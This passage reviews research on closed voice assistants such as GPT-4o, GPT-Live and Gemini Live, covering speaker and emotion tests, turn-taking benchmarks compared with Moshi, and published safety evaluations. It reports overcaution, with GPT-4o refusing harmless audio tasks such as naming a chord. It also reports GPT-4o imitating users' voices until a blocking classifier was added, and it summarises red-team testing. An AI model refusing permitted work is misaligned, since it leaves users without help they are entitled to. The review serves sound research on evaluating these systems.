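| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 14.5 |

GPT-4o has the lowest speaker score in the table, 10.5%, but Liao and colleagues found that it had refused 89.5% of these questions and answered all the others correctly. A model that guessed on every question would score about 50%, so a score this far below chance is itself a sign of refusals. If GPT-4o had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 100%. Its perfect record on the questions it answered is not a reliable guide to how it would have done on the rest, because it may have answered only the easiest pairs.

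The open model Qwen2.5-Omni also refused many of the speaker questions, but it made mistakes when it did answer. The closed models had no advantage on emotion. Kimi-Audio, with a 7B backbone, scored about twice as high as GPT-4o and Gemini, and the much larger Qwen3-Omni scored no higher than those two. This fits SODA's finding that acoustic understanding hardly improves with model size.

An earlier paper, *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested the audio version that OpenAI offered developers in October 2024. The model refused nearly every question about age and gender. It compared speakers on one dataset but refused the same task on another. Refusals also kept its scores between 0% and 1.6% on two-way questions about whether audio was artificially generated or altered. It did answer questions about emotion, and performed similarly to Qwen2-Audio.

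Lin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o refused some tasks because of low confidence rather than policy, since it also declined harmless ones such as identifying a chord. A refusal therefore may not show whether GPT-4o can do the task. The team counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and by asking a language model to classify the replies, but both methods produced errors. The language model misclassified ordinary transcriptions as refusals, and the word search missed cases in which GPT-4o returned song lyrics instead of doing the task.

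A later version of GPT-4o's audio model, from June 2025, behaved quite differently. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, asked it and five other models to describe two celebrity voices, judge whether they belonged to the same person and give a confidence score. GPT-4o gave a usable answer in all but 0.05% of cases. It mentioned the speaker's gender nearly every time and was right in 97% of those cases.

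Thebaud and colleagues report equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often, which is 50% for guessing. On the standard set of pairs, GPT-4o's rate was 22.6%, compared with 37.0% for a 7B Qwen2.5 model, 43.6% for Kimi-Audio, 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.9% for a dedicated speaker recognition system. GPT-4o's rate rose to 38.9% on a harder set, where both voices in a pair always had the same gender, so it evidently relied heavily on gender and other coarse features, as the open models seem to. The three studies show that one refusal rate cannot describe "GPT-4o voice" as a whole. They differ in model version, recordings and wording, so they don't show which of these determines whether GPT-4o refuses.

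### One sentence in two tones

Suppose a user says "The results came back today", once cheerfully and once through tears. The three cases lead to different predictions:

| Case | Reply to the cheerful version | Reply to the tearful version | If asked how the speaker sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | "What did they show?" | "What did they show?" | Guesses |
| Present but unused | "What did they show?" | "What did they show?" | May answer correctly, or may guess |
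| Used but withheld | "That sounds like good news!" | "I'm sorry, do you want to talk about it?" | Declines |

A tester who only asks how the speaker sounds could take the third case for the first. To tell them apart from outside, the tester also has to examine ordinary replies:

1. Record many people saying neutral sentences in both tones. Keep the pairs whose tone human listeners recognise and whose transcripts are identical.
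2. Play each recording several times in new sessions. Compare the replies to opposite tones with repeated replies to the same recording, since a model's wording varies anyway.
3. Have a flat voice state the emotion: "I'm in tears. The results came back today." This shows whether the model adapts when the words reveal the emotion.
4. In separate sessions, ask which of the two tones the speaker used. Vary the wording and count refusals separately from errors.

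If replies to opposite tones differ more than repeated replies to the same input do, the model uses tone, whatever happens in step 4. Refusals in step 4 would then suggest that the model is withholding what it detects. If ordinary replies don't differ but the direct answers are better than chance, the model has the information but doesn't use it in conversation. If the reply stays the same even in step 3, the model probably responds in the same manner to everything, so its unchanged replies are little evidence of what it can hear.

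A model that fails both tests may lack the information, or may hold it in a form that never affects its answers, as some of Peng and Nuchged's models partly did. A model that was trained to refuse and always responds in a neutral manner would also fail both. Outsiders can therefore prove that a model has the information, by finding any task that it succeeds on, but they can't prove from failed tests that it doesn't.

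Parts of this test have precedents. In *RoleBreak* (2026), re-synthesising the same utterances in happy, angry and sad voices changed a model's role-playing scores by up to 5.6 points. For step 2, a tester could use the measure in *Sympatheia* (2026), the average similarity between replies to different emotions. A scale from *EmoS* (2026) would help with scoring because it distinguishes replies that misjudge an emotion (2 points out of 4) from replies that miss it (1 point). Human raters should judge how the replies sound because, according to *AEQ-Bench* (2026), automatic descriptions of machine voices tend to be too favourable.

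The most direct evidence about GPT-4o comes from *EchoMind* (2025), which compared replies to the same words spoken with different vocal cues. GPT-4o-Audio's replies varied the most, with a score of 3.50, and every other model scored above 3.0. So GPT-4o-Audio probably uses tone at least as much as the open models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio. The score would be easier to interpret alongside a score for repeated replies to the same recording.

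### Which findings outsiders can check

Any finding based only on a model's answers can be checked on a closed system. This includes LISTEN's results on conflicts between words and voice, Koduru and colleagues' ratio of words to style, and models' reliance on gender when comparing speakers. LISTEN already has results for Gemini 2.5, though Gemini Live no longer uses that model. Running LISTEN on OpenAI's models would be simple, since Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o answers questions about emotion. With GPT-Live, the tester would need sentences that the voice model answers itself, because requests it delegates to the text model probably arrive without the user's tone.

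A closed model's replies cannot show where tone is lost, such as whether GPT-4o's encoder preserves speaking style as well as Qwen2-Audio's does, or whether GPT-Live's late layers hold an emotion that its answers don't reflect. It is reasonable to expect that those layers hold more than the answers express, because this recurs in open models with different encoders and text backbones. It is much harder to predict how much of that information a closed model uses, since Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni differ greatly in how much they use even though they come from the same company.

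## Turn-taking research on Moshi and its relevance to deployed assistants

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks when. Moshi learned it in training and has no separate program for it. In each 80-millisecond frame, the network either outputs padding and stays quiet or starts a word. Until July 2026, ChatGPT Voice instead used a turn detector outside the model to determine when it could answer. Research on how Moshi times its speech was therefore of little use for understanding ChatGPT until GPT-Live moved that decision into the model.

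### Pauses, gaps and overlaps

The basic turn-taking events are easy to define on a recording with one track per speaker. *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats any stretch of speech with more than 200 milliseconds of silence on both sides as one unit. Silence between two units from the same speaker is a pause, and silence between units from different speakers is a gap. When both people speak at once, the second speaker's words are a backchannel if they only show attention, like a murmured "right", and an interruption if the speaker is trying to take over.

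A silence is a pause if the same person speaks next and a gap if someone else does, so nobody can be sure which it is while it lasts. Its length is a poor guide, since Arora and colleagues cite research showing that pauses within one person's turn tend to be longer than the gaps between speakers.

| Event | What the assistant should do | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses | Stay quiet | Share of pauses in which it starts to speak |
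| The user finishes | Answer promptly | Share of turns it takes; delay before the first sound |
| The user interrupts | Stop and deal with the new request | Share of interruptions to which it yields; time until it is silent |
| The user talks at length | Give an occasional backchannel | Number of backchannels; timing compared with people's |
| The user murmurs "ok" during an answer | Keep talking | Share of answers that the murmur derails |

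According to *TurnBench* (2026), each full-duplex benchmark defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way, so one model can get very different scores for what looks like the same behaviour.

### Full-Duplex-Bench

Researchers often use the Full-Duplex-Bench series to compare models. (FD-Bench, despite its name, is a separate series, as *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns.) The first version plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and calculates the turn-over rate:

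TOR = clips in which the model takes the turn / all clips

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) lists 353 clips with pauses, 55 for backchannels, 119 in which the user finishes speaking, and 200 with interruptions. A good model rarely takes the turn in the first two sets and usually takes it in the other two. The scores have to be read together because a model that never speaks would get a perfect score on pauses.

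The benchmark also compares the timing of the model's backchannels with people's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*). Here *P* and *Q* are the distributions of the model's and people's backchannels over a clip, and *M* is the average of the two. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A model can have a high turn-over rate and still reply slowly. *D2* (2026) lists a rate of 85.7% for the open model BayLing-Duplex after users finish speaking, but with a delay of 5.57 seconds. On a different benchmark, which sets a time limit, the same model took only 11.7% of its turns successfully. The two benchmarks also use different recordings, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

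Later versions test other abilities:

- *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) adds sound while the model is talking: interruptions, backchannels, background speech, and someone speaking to the user. It measures how quickly the model stops and whether it then responds or resumes.
- Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, introduced longer conversations with an automated examiner. That examiner is GPT-Realtime, which makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do, according to *Instruct-FD* (2026).
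- Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested whether assistants call the right tools when a spoken request contains hesitations and self-corrections.

None of these tests requires access to a model's weights, so researchers can run them on closed systems. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) takes its version 1.5 scores for Moshi, Gemini Live and GPT-4o Realtime from the benchmark's developers, and *Context Spanning* (2026) compares PersonaPlex and Gemini Live 2.5 on version 1. A closed system's result can also depend on its settings. For version 3, *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) ran GPT-Realtime with a "semantic" voice activity detector, which would presumably end turns at different times than one based only on silence.

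### How Moshi behaved with people

*Talking Turns* recorded about four hours of conversation with Moshi and about four with a small open cascade that used a voice activity detector. The eleven participants were mainly the researchers and their colleagues. Gaps between speakers took up 11.8% of the time with Moshi and 32.4% with the cascade, so conversations with Moshi moved faster.

To assess the timing, Arora and colleagues trained a judge model on 2,000 human phone conversations. Every 40 milliseconds, the judge predicts whether the speaker will continue, the other person will take over, someone will interrupt or murmur, or both will be silent. The researchers compared these predictions with what Moshi and the cascade did.

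When the user fell silent, Moshi started to speak in 32.7% of cases and the cascade in 37.1%. Arora and colleagues consider the cascade's rate much higher than that of people. People started to speak in 15.9% of cases in the phone conversations used as the main reference, but in 32.9% in other human conversations, nearly the same as Moshi's rate. These figures also include silences after the user had finished, so they are not error rates.

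According to the judge's labels, Moshi stayed silent in 2.21% of all decisions when it should have spoken, and in 2.09% it interrupted when it should have let the user continue. It also almost never gave backchannels. When users interrupted Moshi, they took over the conversation only 17.4% of the time, compared with about 60% in human conversations and with the cascade. This last result is the least certain, because there were few user interruptions and the judge's labels matched human judgments less often for them than for other events.

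The study also tested how well models can predict a change of speaker from the preceding audio. Whisper combined with GPT-4o was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the judge and 50% for guessing. So the words alone give some indication that a speaker is about to finish, but they didn't help GPT-4o predict when someone would interrupt or murmur.

### Moshi and closed models on the same recordings

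In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, four of them closed, on 4,691 items, just over half of them from real conversations. They scored each action in two stages. The first score measures how often the model took the right action at the right moment. The second covers only items that passed the first stage and measures how often the model then followed through, for example by giving a suitable answer after taking the turn.

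| Action | Moshi | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the user holds the floor | 82.2% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 85.4% | 99.8% / 95.7% |
| Ignore speech not meant for it | 32.5% / 89.2% | 79.0% / 81.3% | 93.5% / 73.8% |
| Take the turn | 36.2% / 19.4% | 38.3% / 82.2% | 27.5% / 83.0% |
| Give a backchannel | 6.2% / 60.0% | 1.0% / 50.0% | 0.2% / 100.0% |
| Stop when interrupted | 98.0% / 70.7% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
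| Keep talking when it should | 46.8% / 58.1% | 70.0% / 57.3% | 57.2% / 39.3% |
| Resume after an interruption | 61.1% / 28.0% | 97.0% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 90.3% |
| Interrupt when needed | 67.5% / 0.0% | 1.8% / 14.3% | 8.8% / 8.6% |

Moshi took the turn within the time limit about as often as the closed models, but its answers were much worse. The share of items with both a timely start and a suitable answer, calculated by multiplying the two scores, was 7% for Moshi, 31% for Gemini and 23% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. When a closed assistant feels better to talk to than Moshi, the quality of its answers may therefore be a bigger reason than its timing.

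Moshi's high score for interrupting is misleading. It never went on to give the needed intervention, such as a warning, and it spoke about four seconds too early on average. It was probably talking over the user for no good reason, which counts as a success in the first-stage score.

Moshi stopped for 98% of interruptions in Dong and colleagues' test, but users in Arora and colleagues' study, *Talking Turns*, rarely managed to take over from it. Dong and colleagues used prerecorded interruptions and scored whether Moshi fell silent at all, while Arora and colleagues looked at spontaneous overlaps and who kept the floor. A developer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Moshi handles interruptions, depending on which study they read.

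### The effect of further training

PersonaPlex is useful for comparison because it is Moshi with further training. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested both models and two closed systems in August 2026, and GPT-Live-1 in September. The table gives the share of items that each system passed:

| Test | Moshi | PersonaPlex | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | GPT-Live-1 |
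|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits through a 1.5-second pause | 29% | 75% | 46% | 87% | 77% |
| Answers when the user finishes | 4% | 18% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Handles an interruption | 36% | 93% | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Gives short backchannels | 78% | 83% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Ignores the user's backchannels | 70% | 77% | 83% | 50% | 97% |
| All timing tests | 41% | 68% | 77% | 70% | 86% |

PersonaPlex did much better than Moshi on pauses and interruptions, so Moshi's problems there don't inevitably follow from its architecture, although PersonaPlex also received an instruction and a voice sample that Moshi did not. PersonaPlex still answered late, with a median delay of 3.3 seconds. Moshi scored 4% on answering because it usually started talking during the question, often with a greeting. The short test clips may have made this worse because each began a new conversation.

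Both models passed most of the backchannel items in this test, although Moshi rarely gave backchannels in the other two studies. To pass an item, a system had to make just one short acknowledgement during a long user turn and say nothing longer. The acknowledgement didn't have to come at a natural moment.

Dong and colleagues also found that training for a particular behaviour can improve it. Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained to use a special token for backchannels, gave them successfully in 31.0% of cases, five times as often as Moshi. They also credit training on interruptions for BayLing-Duplex's scores on stopping and resuming, but this example is less convincing because Moshi scored almost as high on stopping (98.0% against 98.8%) and higher on resuming (61.1% against 49.0%).

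Training a model to converse may also affect the quality of its answers. The paper on DuplexPO, a reinforcement-learning method, argues that full-duplex models do worse at dialogue when they learn what to say and when to speak from a single objective (cited in He et al.). Whether GPT-Live has this problem depends on how OpenAI trained it, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

If turn-taking varies this much between two models with the same architecture, we cannot predict GPT-Live's scores from Moshi's, even if those two also share an architecture. The finding that training strongly affects timing is more likely to transfer, so an update could change GPT-Live's timing without changing its architecture.

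### ChatGPT Voice with a turn detector

In Advanced Voice Mode, a voice activity detector started the reply, so the network could not learn, as Moshi can, to wait longer after an unfinished sentence. Studies of cascades that also used these detectors were therefore more relevant to Advanced Voice Mode's timing than research on Moshi.

Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) compares the old and new systems in the ChatGPT app, one day after GPT-Live's launch. Agora sells networks for live audio and discloses its interest in the results. It played recorded speech to a phone through an artificial mouth, 30 times for each condition:

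| | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops talking because of background speech | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stops talking because of a cough | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Answers background voices while idle | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Time to stop when the user interrupts | About 0.9 seconds | About 1.4 seconds |
| Typical time to reply | About 1.3 seconds | About 1.1 seconds |

GPT-Live's median reply was only about 0.2 seconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode's, but its reply times were much more consistent. One in ten of Advanced Voice Mode's replies took more than 2.3 seconds, while nine in ten of GPT-Live's took at most 0.1 seconds longer than its median.

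The slower stop is probably linked to the resistance to background speech. Checking whether the user is interrupting takes time, and a system that instead stops at any sound is faster but often stops when it shouldn't. Agora gives the same explanation but notes that the network and the app also add to the delay.

GPT-Live answers background voices, a new fault that resembles Moshi's failure to ignore speech not meant for it. In both systems, the model itself has to decide whether someone is addressing it. Other open full-duplex models avoid the problem; Voila-Autonomous, for example, stayed quiet in 99.0% of such cases in *DuplexAct*. Leaving this decision to the model can therefore cause the fault, but does not always do so.

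### OpenAI's 30-point gain and an independent test

OpenAI reports that its GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on "Full Duplex Bench", but the combined score does not show which behaviours improved. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's head-to-head conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time. That figure covers the overall experience as well as timing.

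The closest independent check is *InteractionBench*, although it uses different recordings and rules. GPT-Live-1 passed 86% of the timing tests and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 70%. Nearly all of the difference came from backchannels. GPT-Live-1 gave them more often and was much less likely to lose track of what it was saying when the user murmured "ok". It was slightly better at answering and at handling interruptions, and slightly worse at waiting through pauses.

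He and colleagues then found that much of GPT-Live's 86% depended on network delay. They timed each system's speech when it reached their computer. GPT-Live also reports times from its own server, and by that clock its speech began about 1.47 seconds earlier. The results changed as follows:

| Test | As heard by the user | On GPT-Live's server clock |
|---|---|---|
| Waits through a 1.5-second pause | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
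| Answers when the user finishes | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Handles an interruption | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Gives short backchannels | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Ignores the user's backchannels | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| All timing tests | 86% | 56% |

GPT-Live's first sound arrived a median of 1.21 seconds after the user finished a question. Subtracting the delay gives −0.26 seconds, so the model typically began its answer about a quarter of a second before the user had finished. This may not be a mistake. He and colleagues cite *TurnBench*'s finding that when people hand over a turn, the next speaker starts a median of 0.15 seconds before the previous one finishes. Their own rule, which allows a reply to start at most 0.05 seconds early, is strict by comparison.

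Speaking during pauses is harder to excuse. If GPT-Live starts half a second into a 1.5-second pause, the user hears it 1.97 seconds after the pause began, almost half a second after they resumed talking. The test counts this as a success because the speech reached the user after the pause, even though the assistant is talking over them.

By its own clock, GPT-Live waited through 7% of the pauses, compared with 29% for Moshi, which ran locally without network delay. The closed systems had instructions to jump in and correct grammar if the user asked, while Moshi had no instructions. Some of GPT-Live's speech during pauses was unrequested grammar correction, so the result does not establish that it is generally worse than Moshi at waiting through pauses. He et al. did not repeat the test without that instruction, so it is unknown how much of the difference the instruction caused.

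They could not make the same correction for GPT-Realtime-2.1 or Gemini, which don't report server times, so the 16-point advantage over GPT-Realtime-2.1 might be larger or smaller without network delay. The delay in ChatGPT's own app may also differ from the delay in this test, where the researchers connected to the API through a proxy.

### What controls Gemini Live's turns

*DuplexAct* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live among its full-duplex models, but the settings in *InteractionBench* suggest that it did not meet the strict definition. *InteractionBench* ran the model with Google's automatic activity detection, which ended the user's turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. Research on silence detectors was therefore more relevant to that configuration than research on Moshi.

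Those tests took place in August 2026, and Gemini Live has run on Gemini 4 Live since December 2. Google has not disclosed whether a silence detector still controls its turns. If the new model's API offers the same threshold setting, a tester could raise it from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If replies then came about half a second later, a silence detector would be controlling them. The setting's existence alone would not show this, since OpenAI also offers turn detection to developers who use GPT-Live-1, a model that does not need it to decide when to speak.

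Gemini's pause score also depends on delay. Gemini and GPT-Realtime-2.1 both had a detector threshold of 500 milliseconds, so the detector should treat every 1.5-second pause as the end of a turn. Yet Gemini passed 46% of those items and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 87%. Gemini normally took 1.12 seconds to answer, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.46. GPT-Realtime-2.1 probably did better partly because many of its replies were not ready before the user resumed speaking.

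### A pause of 700 milliseconds

Suppose a user says "Can I take ibuprofen with", pauses for 700 milliseconds to read the box, and then names a blood-pressure drug. A turn-based system treats 500 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, and its reply takes another 300 milliseconds to reach the user.

| Time since "with" | Turn-based system | Moshi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The detector starts timing the silence | The model continues to process frames |
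| 500 ms | The detector ends the turn, and the model gets half a question | The model has had six chances to start speaking |
| 700 ms | The user names the drug | The model has had eight chances |
| 800 ms | The reply begins, over the user's voice | If it has stayed quiet, it is hearing the drug's name |

After 500 milliseconds of silence, the detector mistakes the user's pause for the end of their turn, however good the model behind it is. Some systems cancel the reply when the user resumes speaking, so the user may never notice the mistake. A threshold of 800 milliseconds would prevent it but delay every reply by another 300 milliseconds.

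In Moshi, the outcome depends on the probability of starting a word in each frame. If *p*ᵢ is that probability in frame *i*, the chance that the model stays quiet through *n* frames is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose *p* is 2% in every frame, because "with" makes it clear that more is coming. The probability that Moshi stays quiet through all eight frames is then 0.98⁸, or 85%. If *p* is 10%, the probability falls to 43%. After a complete question, *p* should be much higher. At 30%, the model would start after an average of 3.3 frames, or about 270 milliseconds. Unlike a silence detector, the model can therefore wait after an unfinished sentence and respond quickly after a finished one, if it has learned to tell them apart.

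Longer pauses still risk an interruption. With a 2% chance of speaking in each frame, the model has only a 70% chance of staying quiet for 1.5 seconds. If GPT-Live works similarly, this could explain why OpenAI warns that long pauses may cause it to respond.

Researchers with access to the weights can change *p* directly. Arora and colleagues suggest altering the score of the token with which Moshi starts a word, though they did not test this. Adding *b* to the score multiplies the token's odds by *e*ᵇ. With *b* = −1, a *p* of 2% during the 700-millisecond pause would fall to 0.7%, and Moshi would stay quiet through the pause 94% of the time. But a *p* of 30% after a complete question would fall to 14%, so the average wait would grow from 270 to about 590 milliseconds. A uniform change therefore delays replies, as a longer silence threshold does.

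The suggestion is to raise the score when the user falls silent and lower it while the user is speaking. Raising it during silences would help when Moshi fails to answer, but would also make Moshi more likely to speak when the user is only thinking. That change needs to be combined with a way to tell pauses within a user's turn from gaps between turns.

Network delay could hide all of GPT-Live's mistakes in this example. With the 1.47-second delay that He and colleagues measured, nothing the model said during a 700-millisecond pause would reach the user until the pause was over. A test that counted only speech heard during the pause would give GPT-Live a perfect score even if the model started to answer during every pause.

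### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

OpenAI says that GPT-Live makes many decisions per second about whether to speak. Moshi does too. But open models that work this way use different mechanisms. Moshi's text stream switches from padding to a word when it starts speaking. BayLing-Duplex generates a token that marks its state as silent or speaking, and Lychee-FD has a separate output that signals when to start and stop. A change to Moshi's padding token would have no direct equivalent in Lychee-FD, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether there would be one in GPT-Live.

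GPT-Live's frame rate is also undisclosed. If it made ten decisions per second instead of Moshi's 12.5, it would have seven chances to speak in the 700-millisecond pause. Having fewer chances would not by itself make it wait longer, because training would also affect how likely it is to speak at each one. Its training data could have a larger effect, especially if the data includes pauses from real conversations with ChatGPT Voice.

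Research on Moshi's internal workings can still suggest explanations to test. As described earlier, Chang and colleagues found predictions of the user's next word in the middle layers of PersonaPlex. A model that expects a drug name after "with" might keep listening for it. To check whether such expectations influence timing, a researcher could remove them from PersonaPlex's activations during pauses and measure whether it starts to speak more often. This is feasible because Chang and colleagues' method, activation steering, changes a full-duplex model's activations while it is running.

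Outsiders can test only the behaviour that this explanation predicts for GPT-Live. They could play "Can I take ibuprofen" and "Can I take ibuprofen with", each followed by the same silence, and use GPT-Live's server clock to compare when it starts to speak. To separate the effect of the words from that of intonation, they could repeat the test with a flat synthetic voice. If GPT-Live waits longer after "with" in both versions, it is probably using the words. That would mean it doesn't rely on silence alone, but it could still be using the words differently from PersonaPlex.

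## Safety training and safeguards reported for closed voice systems

A recording of a closed assistant refusing a request does not show what caused the refusal. The developer can test the possible causes separately, and it publishes some of the results in a system card or model card when it releases a model. OpenAI and Google choose the prompts, grade the replies and decide which results to publish. The cards do not include the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests from them. Interpreting a score requires knowing which version the company tested, what input the model received and which safeguards were running.

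### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Between them they spoke 45 languages, and they worked from early March to late June 2024 in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Internal tool, one exchange at a time |
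| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Internal tool, some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions, including release candidates, with better safeguards | Internal tool, longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, in real time |

Only the fourth phase tested the app that the public would use. Either the model's training or a filter could have stopped an attack that failed there. OpenAI does not report how many attacks succeeded in any phase. It used the findings mainly to design tests with numerical scores.

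For the main test of refusals, OpenAI turned existing written safety prompts into speech and scored the transcripts of GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI measured how often GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. The body of the card and its appendix give different figures for both:

| | Written prompts | Spoken prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers (body) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
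| Avoids unsafe answers (appendix) | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Avoids needless refusals (body) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Avoids needless refusals (appendix) | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Text and speech scores are within two points of each other in every row, and OpenAI concluded that the refusals GPT-4o had learned for text carried over to speech. The appendix results may also mean that the prompts were too easy to reveal a difference, since GPT-4o scored at least 0.98 in speech on all six of the most serious categories, such as instructions for self-harm.

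Applying a finding from text to speech within one model is a much smaller step than applying it to another company's model. Yet OpenAI showed only that GPT-4o's refusals carry over from text to speech, and did not show this for other behavior. It tested the model's medical knowledge in text and noted that the results might not hold for speech.

Most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities also used text, but it tested persuasion by voice with more than 3,800 people in the United States. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted their political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and recorded clips of GPT-4o shifted them 78% as much as clips of a person. OpenAI rated the 2024 model's voice a low risk for persuasion.

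### Unapproved voices, accents and noise

GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice does not match the preset one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

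False alarms probably make up a much larger share of flagged clips in ordinary use than in the test, because real deviations are rare. If half of the clips in the English test were deviations, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. At that rate, if only one clip in 1,000 deviates in ordinary use, the classifier will flag about 42 normal clips for each real deviation. OpenAI does not disclose the mix of clips in its test, so the 42 is only an illustration. OpenAI acknowledges that the system ends more non-English conversations than necessary.

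The classifier is separate from GPT-4o, so a study of a voice model alone could not predict the classifier's effect. If an open model imitates its users, GPT-4o might do the same, but ChatGPT's users would still rarely hear it because of the classifier.

OpenAI tested accents by having its synthesiser read prompts in three of its own voices and in 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices than with OpenAI's own, but the difference was not significant. Its refusals did not vary with the voice.

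OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence, but no figures, that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the audio was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it. OpenAI ran its moderation classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model said, so noise that garbled a transcript could hide a request that GPT-4o had understood. Like a cascade, this kind of filter also can't detect anything that only the voice conveys, such as that the speaker sounds like a child.

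### GPT-Live on real and synthetic prompts

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of voice tests. The first uses recordings from people who agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates the response. It is unclear whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript, but OpenAI calls the tests "voice-native", which suggests that the model received the recording. If it received only the transcript, the users' tone and background noise did not affect the scores.

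For the second set, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate prompts that targeted difficult cases, then converted the prompts to speech. OpenAI states that the model received audio for this set.

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer. In an earlier card for its text model GPT-5, OpenAI says its "emotional reliance" tests check for content that violates its policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The category probably means the same here.

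| Category | Real prompts: AVM | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: AVM | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
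| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, shows a similar pattern. On real prompts about illicit behaviour, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for its predecessor. Both models scored 0.78 on real prompts about emotional reliance, but on synthetic prompts about it the score rose from 0.72 to 0.89.

Scores from different system cards are not comparable. In the appendix of the 2024 card, GPT-4o scored 1.0 on spoken prompts about illicit behaviour. In 2026, the latest model behind Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.63 on synthetic spoken prompts about the same topic. The model may have changed in those two years, but OpenAI also chose the newer prompts to be hard for it, so the lower score is not evidence of a decline.

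### Why the two sets disagree

GPT-Live-1 scored 19 points higher than its predecessor on the emotional reliance evaluation with synthetic prompts, but 6 points lower with real ones. OpenAI says this is because the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, whereas real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history and include persistent attempts to push the model towards unsafe replies. It adds that failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe.

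A model could learn to handle a synthetic prompt such as "Promise you'll never leave me, you're all I need" but miss subtler signs from real users. Someone might chat about the day for twenty minutes and then mention cancelling dinner with a friend to keep talking.

The other scores partly support this explanation. Advanced Voice Mode did worse on synthetic prompts than on real ones in all six shared categories, while GPT-Live-1 did at least as well on synthetic prompts in every category except mental health. This would be expected if the new training had mainly fixed the clear cases. The synthetic prompts may also resemble the training examples more than real conversations do, because OpenAI generated them from policies that its safety training presumably follows too.

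A study by the research organisation Transluce found a comparable difference in chatbots. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still responded poorly to more ambiguous requests, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide.

OpenAI describes the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 as not statistically significant, but it doesn't report the number of prompts. If the scores are shares of prompts that passed, a 6-point difference would be non-significant in a standard test at the 5% level only with fewer than about 270 prompts. The set was therefore probably too small to rule out a real decline of several points.

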